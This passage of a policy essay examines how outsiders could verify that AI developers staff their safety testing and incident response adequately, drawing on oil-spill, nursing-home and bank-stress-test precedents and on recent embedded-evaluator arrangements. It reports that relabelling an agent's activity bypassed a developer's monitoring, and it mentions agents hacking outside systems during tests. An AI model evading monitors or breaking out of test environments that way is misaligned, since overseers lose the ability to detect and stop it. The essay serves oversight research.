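An outsider checking a developer should therefore ask for hours by week, and by shift for incident responders. A yearly average would not show that nobody was on duty on a Saturday night, and OpenAI's warnings before and after the Hugging Face break-in came mostly at weekends. The outsider should also look for safety teams with too few staff, as well as those with none. PALTmed (2025), an association for doctors in long-term care, summarised a federal review which found that the agency flagged only homes with no registered nurse hours, and not those with some hours but fewer than the required eight a day.

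The invented company's organisation chart lists twelve evaluators. Suppose its calendars and task logs show that three of them have been on loan to a product team all year. The other nine provide 12,420 hours, but eight releases need 14,400, so the team is 1,980 hours short and its reserve margin is −14% instead of 15%. Short loans would be less serious, because the original reserve of 2,160 hours could cover for three absent people for 24 weeks if there were no incidents that year.

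Payroll records can be wrong too. For *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked 100 items from March 2024. For 45 of them, the homes' documents did not support the hours reported. The inspector general estimated that about 938,000 registered nurse hours that month, or 5%, lacked support. According to LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, the errors arose because some homes reported hours that nobody had worked, or counted meal breaks and training. Others left out hours that staff had worked and been paid for, so not every error made a home look better.

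A 5% error matters when the reserve is thin. For the team of twelve, it would be 828 hours, more than a third of the reserve. The most likely errors at a developer, such as counting training days or an evaluator who spent the week fixing a product, are similar to those in nursing homes. Simple automatic checks can catch the most obvious ones. Since 2026, the nursing-home system has rejected any entry of more than 22.5 hours a day for one person. Subtler errors need follow-up, and HHS OIG recommended that the agency's auditor verify whether homes had corrected the problems found in earlier audits.

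Records can also mislead by omitting who worked the hours. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* argues that official turnover figures miss a growing short-term workforce. A developer could likewise fill three empty positions with contractors who leave before learning its systems, and the recorded hours would look the same.

An auditor can learn things from staff and internal documents that time sheets do not show. A congressional subcommittee that investigated Alyeska after the spill obtained a 1988 briefing by the company's vice president of operations, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. He had written that Alyeska could not respond quickly to the middle of the sound with the equipment it had. In its official plan, however, Alyeska assured regulators that it could clean up a 100,000-barrel spill there in less than 48 hours. An auditor who asked the people responsible for the equipment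 might have learned of the problem before the accident. But Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

### Can another project take the resources?

Alyeska's plan allowed five hours to get a barge of equipment to a spill about 30 miles away. It took about fifteen, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990). Crews needed ten hours to find, gather and load equipment in the dark and in bad weather, and another five to tow the barge. If the barge had already been loaded, it could have arrived on time. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors the area's oil industry, adds in *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response* that some of the equipment was under ten feet of snow, a response barge was undergoing maintenance, and there were too few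 trained people.

Alyeska owned much of what it had listed, so an inventory alone might have looked reassuring. The NTSB concluded that the hours lost to the delay had no material effect on the cleanup of so large a spill, but thought the same delay could have mattered a lot in a more manageable one.

Alaska then ordered Alyeska to keep at least twelve responders on duty around the clock and to be able to start containment within two hours. Alyeska had 38 days to comply or risk the closure of its terminal. Federal rules also changed, and tanker owners now have to ensure that responders and equipment are available "by contract or other approved means". *§ 155.1020 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines what qualifies. A contract with a response organisation must name specific people and equipment and ensure that they are available within set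 times in a set area. An owner can also certify that it has the resources under its own direct control. Alternatively, the response organisation can state in a document that it intends to commit the resources and let the Coast Guard verify them through tests, inspections and exercises.

The rules also distinguish a "dedicated response vessel", which does only spill work, from a "vessel of opportunity", which normally does something else. Developers could classify their staff the same way. An evaluator who works only on safety tests is dedicated, while a product engineer who helps when asked is not. Both can be useful, but the engineer may be busy just when a launch is approaching.

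An outsider would ask who can reassign evaluators, who controls the processors, and how often the company has refused the safety team's requests. For OpenAI's Superalignment team, a log of refused requests would have been revealing. The company passes the test if nobody outside the safety team can take these resources without the team's consent, and no other executive can privately waive that rule.

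For the invented team, the terms of the loan matter as well as its length. Suppose the product team must return the three evaluators on request, but the evaluators need two weeks to hand over their work. Each would miss two weeks of a five-week test, so the team would lose 180 hours, a tenth of what the release needs. If the evaluators could return the next day, the loan would do little harm to a scheduled test, though it would still be a poor arrangement for incidents.

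A company could satisfy this test on paper without having a usable reserve. It could reserve old processors that no other team wants, or enough processors but only at night. It could hire an outside testing firm that has promised the same weeks to two other developers. Even the oil rules allow weak commitments, since for some duties an owner only has to name a response organisation that has agreed to be named. Under the salvage and firefighting rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 155.4010*, required quantities and arrival times are "planning criteria, not performance standards". A contract shows only that resources should be available, so an outsider would need a trial to find out whether they arrive.

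### Does an unannounced drill produce the promised response?

The Coast Guard tests spill plans partly through unannounced exercises, in which companies have to notify the right people and deploy equipment. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and British restaurants also arrive unannounced. They suggest something similar for AI developers, in which a visit could come at any time within an agreed period. A company that knows the date can tidy its documents and prepare its staff, as nursing homes did before inspections.

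In a drill, the outsider could run a harmless program that behaves like an AI agent trying to escape its test environment, and time the response. A drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would show whether OpenAI, for example, can meet its 30-minute targets for notifying staff and for pausing the agent in the most severe cases. The company fails if the alert never appears, if nobody responds in time, or if the person who responds has to wait for a manager to wake up.

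Direct trials can uncover faults that nobody would find by reading a plan. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, it found that the system checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity, which then bypassed the monitoring entirely. No responder would have received an alert, however many Anthropic had on duty.

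One successful drill is weak evidence that the reserve exists. In the earlier example with six alerts a day, a single responder on duty left 44% of alerts waiting for more than half an hour. That company would have a 56% chance of passing one drill held at a random time, but only about a 10% chance of passing four in a row. To be 95% confident that fewer than one alert in ten gets a late response, an outsider would need 29 drills without a failure, which few companies would tolerate. It would be better to measure response times from the company's records of real alerts and use a few drills to check that the records are accurate.

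Drills can disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer might have to pause or change a large training run. Evaluators need vetting and secure equipment before they start, which are hard to arrange without revealing the date. The company could arrange both months ahead and tell a few senior people, but not the responders, how to recognise a drill.

The most obvious way to cheat on a drill is to warn the responders. A company can also prepare only for a narrow kind of drill. The Coast Guard's unannounced exercises use a small spill, which federal regulations define as at most 50 barrels, while the Exxon Valdez lost about 258,000. And a company can hold drills without learning from them, as Alyeska did before the Exxon Valdez spill. According to a critique of one of its exercises, its coordinator needed to be at the site of the spill, but when the tanker ran aground, the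 coordinator did not go there with the Coast Guard. Skinner and Reilly concluded that Alyeska had not made adequate use of the critiques. An outsider should therefore ask for the reports of earlier drills and check what the company changed afterwards.

### Does capacity hold when everything happens at once?

Bank stress tests deal with a similar problem, since a bank can have plenty of capital in a normal year and too little in a crisis. In early 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a recession deeper than most forecasters expected, and found that ten needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. The Federal Reserve has run regular tests since then, using scenarios that combine several shocks, such as a jump in unemployment with falls in house and share prices, because a bank that could survive each loss separately may fail if they happen together.

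The regulator writes the scenario, so a bank can't choose an easy one. Alyeska's plan shows why this matters. It included a 200,000-barrel spill, close in size to the Exxon Valdez spill, and estimated that crews would recover about half of the oil. But the scenario assumed daylight and summer weather, and the Exxon Valdez ran aground at night in March. Alyeska had also assembled people and equipment only for the spill it thought most likely, which was less than 1% of the size of the actual one. US rules now define a tanker's worst case as the loss of its entire cargo in bad weather.

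A reasonable scenario for an AI developer would have two releases due at the end of the same five-week period and an incident at the start that occupies six evaluators for twelve weeks. Such overlaps are quite likely, because a training run that finishes a week late is enough to cause one, even if the invented company spaces its eight releases evenly. In July 2026, OpenAI both released GPT-5.6 Sol and had to deal with the Hugging Face break-in.

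In those five weeks, the full team of twelve has 1,800 hours. The two releases need 3,600 and the incident takes 900, so the team is 2,700 hours short. Closing the gap would take 18 more trained evaluators.

The company could delay the launches instead. While six people work on the incident, the other six can finish testing the first model in ten weeks. They can then start on the second, and once the incident is over, the whole team can finish it in week sixteen. The launches would be five and eleven weeks late. If three evaluators are still on loan, only three are left for testing during the incident, and the delays grow to about ten and sixteen weeks.

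A developer could therefore pass this test without employing 30 evaluators. It would need a written rule to postpone a launch when testing is late, and a named person with the authority to apply it. This is easier for AI developers than for banks, because the economy would suffer if banks stopped lending in a recession, while the public loses much less if a new model arrives eleven weeks late. The company would still lose money, so the outsider should ask when it last delayed a launch because testing was late. OpenAI and Anthropic could both point to delays in 2026.

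If a test always uses the same scenario, companies have a reason to prepare only for that one. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and its customers withdrew their money. The bank was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test, but the test's main scenario at the time assumed low or falling rates, so it would probably have missed the problem. Anyone testing AI developers should vary the details each time, for instance by supposing that the two biologists are ill or that the computing cluster fails in the third week.

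### What could a developer publish?

A developer could put the answers on one page and update them every quarter. The entries here are for the invented company after the outsider has discovered the loan. The drill results and computing figures are also invented.

| Item | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 1,800 evaluator-hours for each frontier model, finished before launch | Everyone |
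| Expected load | Eight releases in the next twelve months, 14,400 hours | Total public, dates for reviewers only |
| People | Twelve evaluators, of whom three are on loan and nine available | Everyone |
| Capacity | 12,420 productive hours, a reserve margin of −14% | Everyone |
| Scarcest skill | Biology: 2,760 hours available, 3,200 needed | Reviewers only |
| Computing power | 4 million tokens a minute during each test; only the head of safety can release it | Rule public, amount for reviewers only |
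| Drills | Six unannounced, five on time, slowest response 48 minutes | Everyone, three months later |
| Peak plan | With two releases and an incident, launches move by up to 16 weeks | Everyone |
| Work cut since the last statement | Hacking tests run three times instead of five | Everyone |
| Outside check | Who checked, which records they saw and what the company withheld | Everyone |

The negative margin would be embarrassing, but the company and its critics could use it to work out what would help. If two of the three evaluators returned, the margin would rise to 5%. If none returned, the team could fully test only six of the eight releases, so the company would have to postpone two. Either way, the company would have to solve its shortage of biologists separately, because none of the people on loan is a biologist.

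The row on cut work is needed because the total can look adequate even after a team has quietly shortened its tests. It may be the most useful row for readers of a system card. The row on the outside check matters because a company could otherwise present its own estimates as independently verified.

The statement would need to specify when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should list the assumptions they depend on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. Here, a ninth release or a fourth loan would make the margin wrong, and the company should have to correct it immediately rather than at the end of the quarter.

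### Is headcount the wrong thing to measure?

AI now does a growing share of the testing, so a team of nine with good tools may do more than a team of twelve without them. A company with such tools could fairly object that a negative margin understates what its team can do. An outsider should therefore count the tools, but only as far as the company can show what they achieve.

Oil regulators faced the same question with skimmers, machines that collect oil from the surface of the water. A manufacturer states how much its skimmer can pump, but a skimmer at sea rarely performs that well. eCFR's *§ 254.44 Calculating response equipment effective daily recovery capacities* sets out the formula that operators of offshore oil facilities have to use:

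effective daily capacity = rated hourly capacity × 24 hours × 20%

A skimmer rated at 100 barrels an hour therefore counts as 480 barrels a day instead of 2,400. The discount allows for darkness, waves, cold, thick oil and oil that has mixed with water. A company that wants to use a higher percentage must submit evidence, such as measurements from real spills or proper tests.

Suppose the invented company claims that a new AI tool halves the work per release, from 1,800 hours to 900. If an outsider accepted the claim, the load would fall to 7,200 hours and the nine available evaluators would have a margin of 73%. If the outsider credited only 20% of the claimed saving, each release would need 1,620 hours and the margin would be −4%. If the company then produced records showing that its last three releases took 1,100 hours each, with tests just as thorough, the outsider should use that figure,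 and the margin would be 41%.

The 20% figure is maritime, and there is no particular reason it should fit software. A sensible starting discount for AI tools might be much smaller or larger, and it would need revising as the tools improved. As in the maritime case, the company has to prove its claim, and an untested tool counts for less than its maker promises. The statement has separate rows for computing power and the scarcest skill because these may eventually limit testing more than total hours do.

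Another objection is that hours do not measure quality. Ten hours from an experienced evaluator may be worth more than a hundred from a beginner. Mukamel and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in nursing homes, where average staffing does not capture training, morale or communication. A vice president of the nursing-home trade group told KFF Health News that the overall outcome for residents is what really matters.

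Outcomes would be a better measure than hours if there were enough of them to compare. Nursing homes look after more than a million people, so regulators can compare how often residents fall or end up in hospital. The disasters that AI developers promise to prevent are rare or have never happened, and a company with no reserve could go for years without a disaster. Comparing hours can at least show that a promise is impossible to keep. If the work needs 14,400 hours and the team has 12,420, even a talented team will leave some of it undone unless somebody works unpaid overtime.

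More hours do not guarantee good work, so an outsider also needs some direct test of quality. The outsider could give the evaluators a model with a planted fault, such as a dangerous skill that stays hidden in ordinary tests, and see whether they find it. The outsider could also repeat a sample of the company's tests. Both methods take skilled people and time with the model, but they would protect against a company that meets a target for hours by assigning people who have nothing useful to do.

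### Would the figures help competitors or attackers?

The government publishes nursing homes' daily staffing even though the homes compete for staff and residents. AI developers have more reason to keep such figures private. A company's expected load would reveal how many models it plans to release, and its processor use could reveal when it is training a new one. A list of the hours when few responders are on duty would be useful to an attacker.

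These are good reasons to keep some rows of the statement confidential, but the margin reveals little. A competitor who learned that a testing team had a margin of −14% could not work out the launch dates or the design of the next model. Publishing some figures three months late would make them less useful to rivals and attackers, but also to anyone who wanted to question a release before it happened. Developers have already disclosed comparable figures without obvious harm. Anthropic, for instance, has reported how many hours experts spent on one alignment assessment.

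Reviewers could see the rest under restrictions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an auditing team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse the data and report only the result. The company could still hide an embarrassing figure by calling it a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the company only a narrow right to remove sensitive passages, and let the evaluator state publicly whether the removals affect the conclusions.

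## Who could do the checking, and do they have the capacity?

Whoever runs the five tests needs access to the developer's records, independence from the developer, some power to make it cooperate, and enough staff to do the work. No existing checker has all four.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Power | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Strong | Fines and, in the EU, limits on selling a model | Partly reliant on outside evaluators for technical help |
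| Auditors | Records, systems and staff, in the fullest proposals | Weaker if the company chooses and pays them | A critical report, which matters most where the law requires an audit | A new profession that has to grow quickly |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | Varies, and the company can end the visit | Publication | One to six people on most visits so far |
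| Employees | Their own work and what colleagues tell them | Dependent on the company for their pay | Internal complaints or a report to the authorities | Thousands, but few see the whole picture |

### Regulators

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, restrict the model's sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

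Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. A developer that signs the code promises to give its evaluation teams adequate staff, computing power, engineering support and time. The only amount the code suggests for evaluators is the 20 business days mentioned earlier.

The code also requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). A developer can skip this if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception has the same weakness as OpenAI's "when available and feasible", since both allow a developer to go without outside testing when evaluators are scarce.

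Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems during tests. An investigation could force the companies to hand over records that visitors have no right to see, such as how many people were on call. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the act's exemption for research covers such tests.

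California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main requirements are similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

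Neither state law requires a developer to disclose how many people do its safety work. Both mainly hold a company to what it wrote in its own framework. California could penalise a company much more easily for missing a promised number of evaluator-hours than for failing to provide "sufficient resources", so companies have a reason to leave numbers out. A legislature could remove that incentive by requiring every framework to include such numbers.

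Illinois' SB 315 adds a second kind of checker. Large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law, which also requires a published framework. The audit has the same limitation, because an auditor has little to test when a framework's only standard is "as appropriate."

Regulators also need specialists, and the companies they regulate compete for the same people. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and is a partner of AISI. Working with METR is a sensible way for governments to get expertise quickly, but it leaves them dependent on some of the same evaluators as developers.

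### Auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system. AAL-1 is the best current practice. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones, but consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

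An AAL-1 audit would probably miss a staffing shortage, because an auditor testing one model has little reason to look at calendars and task logs. An AAL-2 audit should be the first to reveal it, since a company-wide assessment can cover how the developer allocates its people and processors. At the invented company, an AAL-2 auditor could discover that three of the twelve evaluators were on loan. If the company had falsified its logs to hide the loan, only an audit at the highest level could be expected to catch it.

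There are too few auditors to do this checking, and Brundage and colleagues count the shortage among the most urgent challenges. They want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a drop in quality, and they propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They also want rules that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Illinois' yearly audits will increase the demand for auditors. If an audit requirement is badly enforced, a company could meet it by hiring an inexperienced firm that accepts whatever the company says.

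### How outsiders got inside

Embedded evaluation has moved much faster. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify its safety practices, and he committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what others did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

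Anthropic's arrangement with METR began first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, says the company wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

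*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that the METR team's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues and cannot veto METR's reports.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them aligned and under control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal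 workings of models, will have OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

None of the four assignments, as OpenAI and its partners describe them, covers whether OpenAI has enough testers or responders. The evaluators may learn something about this while doing their work, but what they can publish depends on the terms of that work.

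| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
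| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | Whether they seem justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team dropped half its tests before a launch. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

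The rule has some merit, because one engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it makes shortages much harder to detect, because they often become known through staff complaints. The public learned about the Superalignment team's failed requests for computing power because about half a dozen people told a reporter.

Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can, however, report which requests OpenAI refused, take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and give that committee the unredacted report.

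### Does OpenAI's pilot meet Altman's pledge?

Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organization's access as "not comparable" to that. This is strong evidence, since Transluce had just negotiated the terms and had little reason to make them sound worse than they were.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show an evaluator that a team had asked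 for help and not got it.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

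Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise. On the published terms, he is right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. It still could, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to broaden access in early 2027, after the pilot.

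Apollo accepted these limits only weeks after arguing for more access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in late September, it called for access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator without legal powers must accept the access a company offers or get none.

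### Employees

Employees usually know first when a team has too much to do. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

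These protections may not cover a tester who reports only that five people are doing the work of eight, unless the shortage breaks a promise in the company's framework or creates a danger serious enough for the law to cover. A framework that set a minimum number of testers would therefore help employees as well as regulators, because having too few would be a clear violation.

OpenAI's own policy is broader. It prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and acknowledges their right to report to government agencies. OpenAI has also run a 24-hour anonymous reporting line since April 2024. Its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. In an undated comparison, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier developer. At the time, xAI,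 Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

A ban on retaliation does little to settle disputes like the one over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Both sides agree that retaliation would be wrong, so the ban doesn't help an outsider decide whose account of the dismissals is right. The details of a staff shortage, such as who was working on which model, are also often confidential, and sharing them with the wrong person gives the company a legitimate reason to act against an employee.

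Evaluators can make it somewhat safer for staff to speak up by asking the company directly whether anyone has raised concerns. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. An evaluator could ask every quarter whether anyone had complained of too little time or too few people. To hide a complaint, the company would then have to refuse to answer or lie.

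### What has inside access added?

METR's work at Anthropic gives the best evidence so far. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about fifteen people and saw internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

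They also learned that Anthropic was less confident in private than in public. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

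METR saw figures on headcount and computing power of the kind needed to check the reserve, which shows that a developer can let outsiders see them. METR used the figures to study the speed of research, so its findings don't show whether Anthropic's safety teams had enough people.

Outside review has also improved Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor and three significant problems, while an earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant ones. Anthropic fixed some of the earlier problems before publication, although some in the final list were new. METR (2026) explained in May 2026 that, after reviewing part of that February's report, it expected Anthropic to change the public version. When a company corrects its report before publication, the final review looks milder than its first draft.

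### Where did the access stop?

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The bigger limit was on what METR could publish. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

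METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation, which is a lot to ask when METR itself is very uncertain.

A year earlier, Anthropic's redactions had been relatively small, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance between secrecy and openness. The change may have more to do with the subject than with Anthropic's attitude. The 2025 report covered whether models might sabotage the company's work, while the new assessment covered how fast the company was advancing, which competitors would very much like to know.

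The redaction terms may also have differed. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, it can redact only narrow categories set in advance, but for the November assessment, METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had started that assessment two months before the announcement, which might explain the broader right. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower terms make a practical difference.

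Checks on staffing could run into the same obstacle. Anthropic lists information about computing power as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. Publishing a reserve margin while keeping the details confidential would work only if the company could not redact the margin too. Both sides would be wise to agree on that before the visit, when neither knows whether the margin will be embarrassing.

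METR and Redwood Research worked under tighter limits when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that the two organizations could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. As a result, the investigators could not test whether the model would behave the same way again, and they had to rely partly on OpenAI for a complete picture. More investigators could have read more of the agents' records in the six days on site, but they would have faced the same restrictions.

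### Do the checkers have a reserve?

The scale of these visits has grown quickly. The table shows the number of people multiplied by the length of each visit, assuming that Apollo's six people work full time.

| Visit | People | Length | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, report published October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
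| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Equivalent of 2.5 | 11 weeks | About 28 |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | About 104 |

Apollo's visit is about 35 times as large as METR's first pilot eight months earlier, but the evaluators also have other work. Between September 22 and November 5, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, testimony to the US Senate, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, its findings on OpenAI's monitoring, and the assessment of Anthropic's research speed. There is no sign that METR missed a deadline, but it would have needed the same people to investigate a new incident in those weeks.

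*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small. METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges thinks only a tiny fraction of METR's staff directly evaluate models. If METR placed six people at each of five developers, it would have five left to build new tests, raise money and run the organisation.

METR can afford to grow. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Assuming an invented figure of $500,000 a year per evaluator, including computing, that would pay for 142 years of one evaluator's work. But METR would take as long as developers do to hire and train experienced evaluators. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

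Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. An organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and the staff who defend it can't spend that time on evaluations.

### Is METR too close to the companies?

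Gyges's more serious objection is that METR is not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from developers for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at RAND, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges speculates that the money was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof.

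METR responds that it is funded by donations, reduces conflicts of interest where it can, and discloses the rest in its reports. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The comparison with bank supervisors, which Gyges finds misleading, came from Anthropic and its chief executive.

METR's record suggests that its close ties to developers have not stopped it from criticizing them. In November it publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement on the early warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence the company had redacted. But public disagreements can't show which questions METR didn't ask because it was too friendly or too busy. A second evaluator with different funders and no shared offices would be a better safeguard than further disclosures.

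The criticism about power is harder to answer. Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR can tell the public if Anthropic ends the arrangement, which would embarrass a company that has made so much of its openness. The prospect of embarrassment may be enough to preserve the arrangement in an ordinary year, but it would be a weak deterrent if a company expected the evaluators to find something more damaging.

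AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses several of these problems. It calls for:

- evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company;
- several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints;
- openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and for a few critical interests;
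- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these conditions, but they signed in a personal capacity. Many others are academics with no obvious stake. OpenAI's pilot meets the second condition but not the fifth.

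Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, falls short of the first. Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator on September 18, the day the letter appeared. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic said that money for such work should come from a shared pool or a government, but that neither source of funding exists yet.

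Accenture could probably supply hundreds of people much sooner than METR could hire them. It currently has the most capacity of any evaluator, but also the most to lose from offending its client. Pooled funding would let Accenture or any other evaluator criticize a client without losing its fee, but Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic to protect.

### What would continuous checking take?

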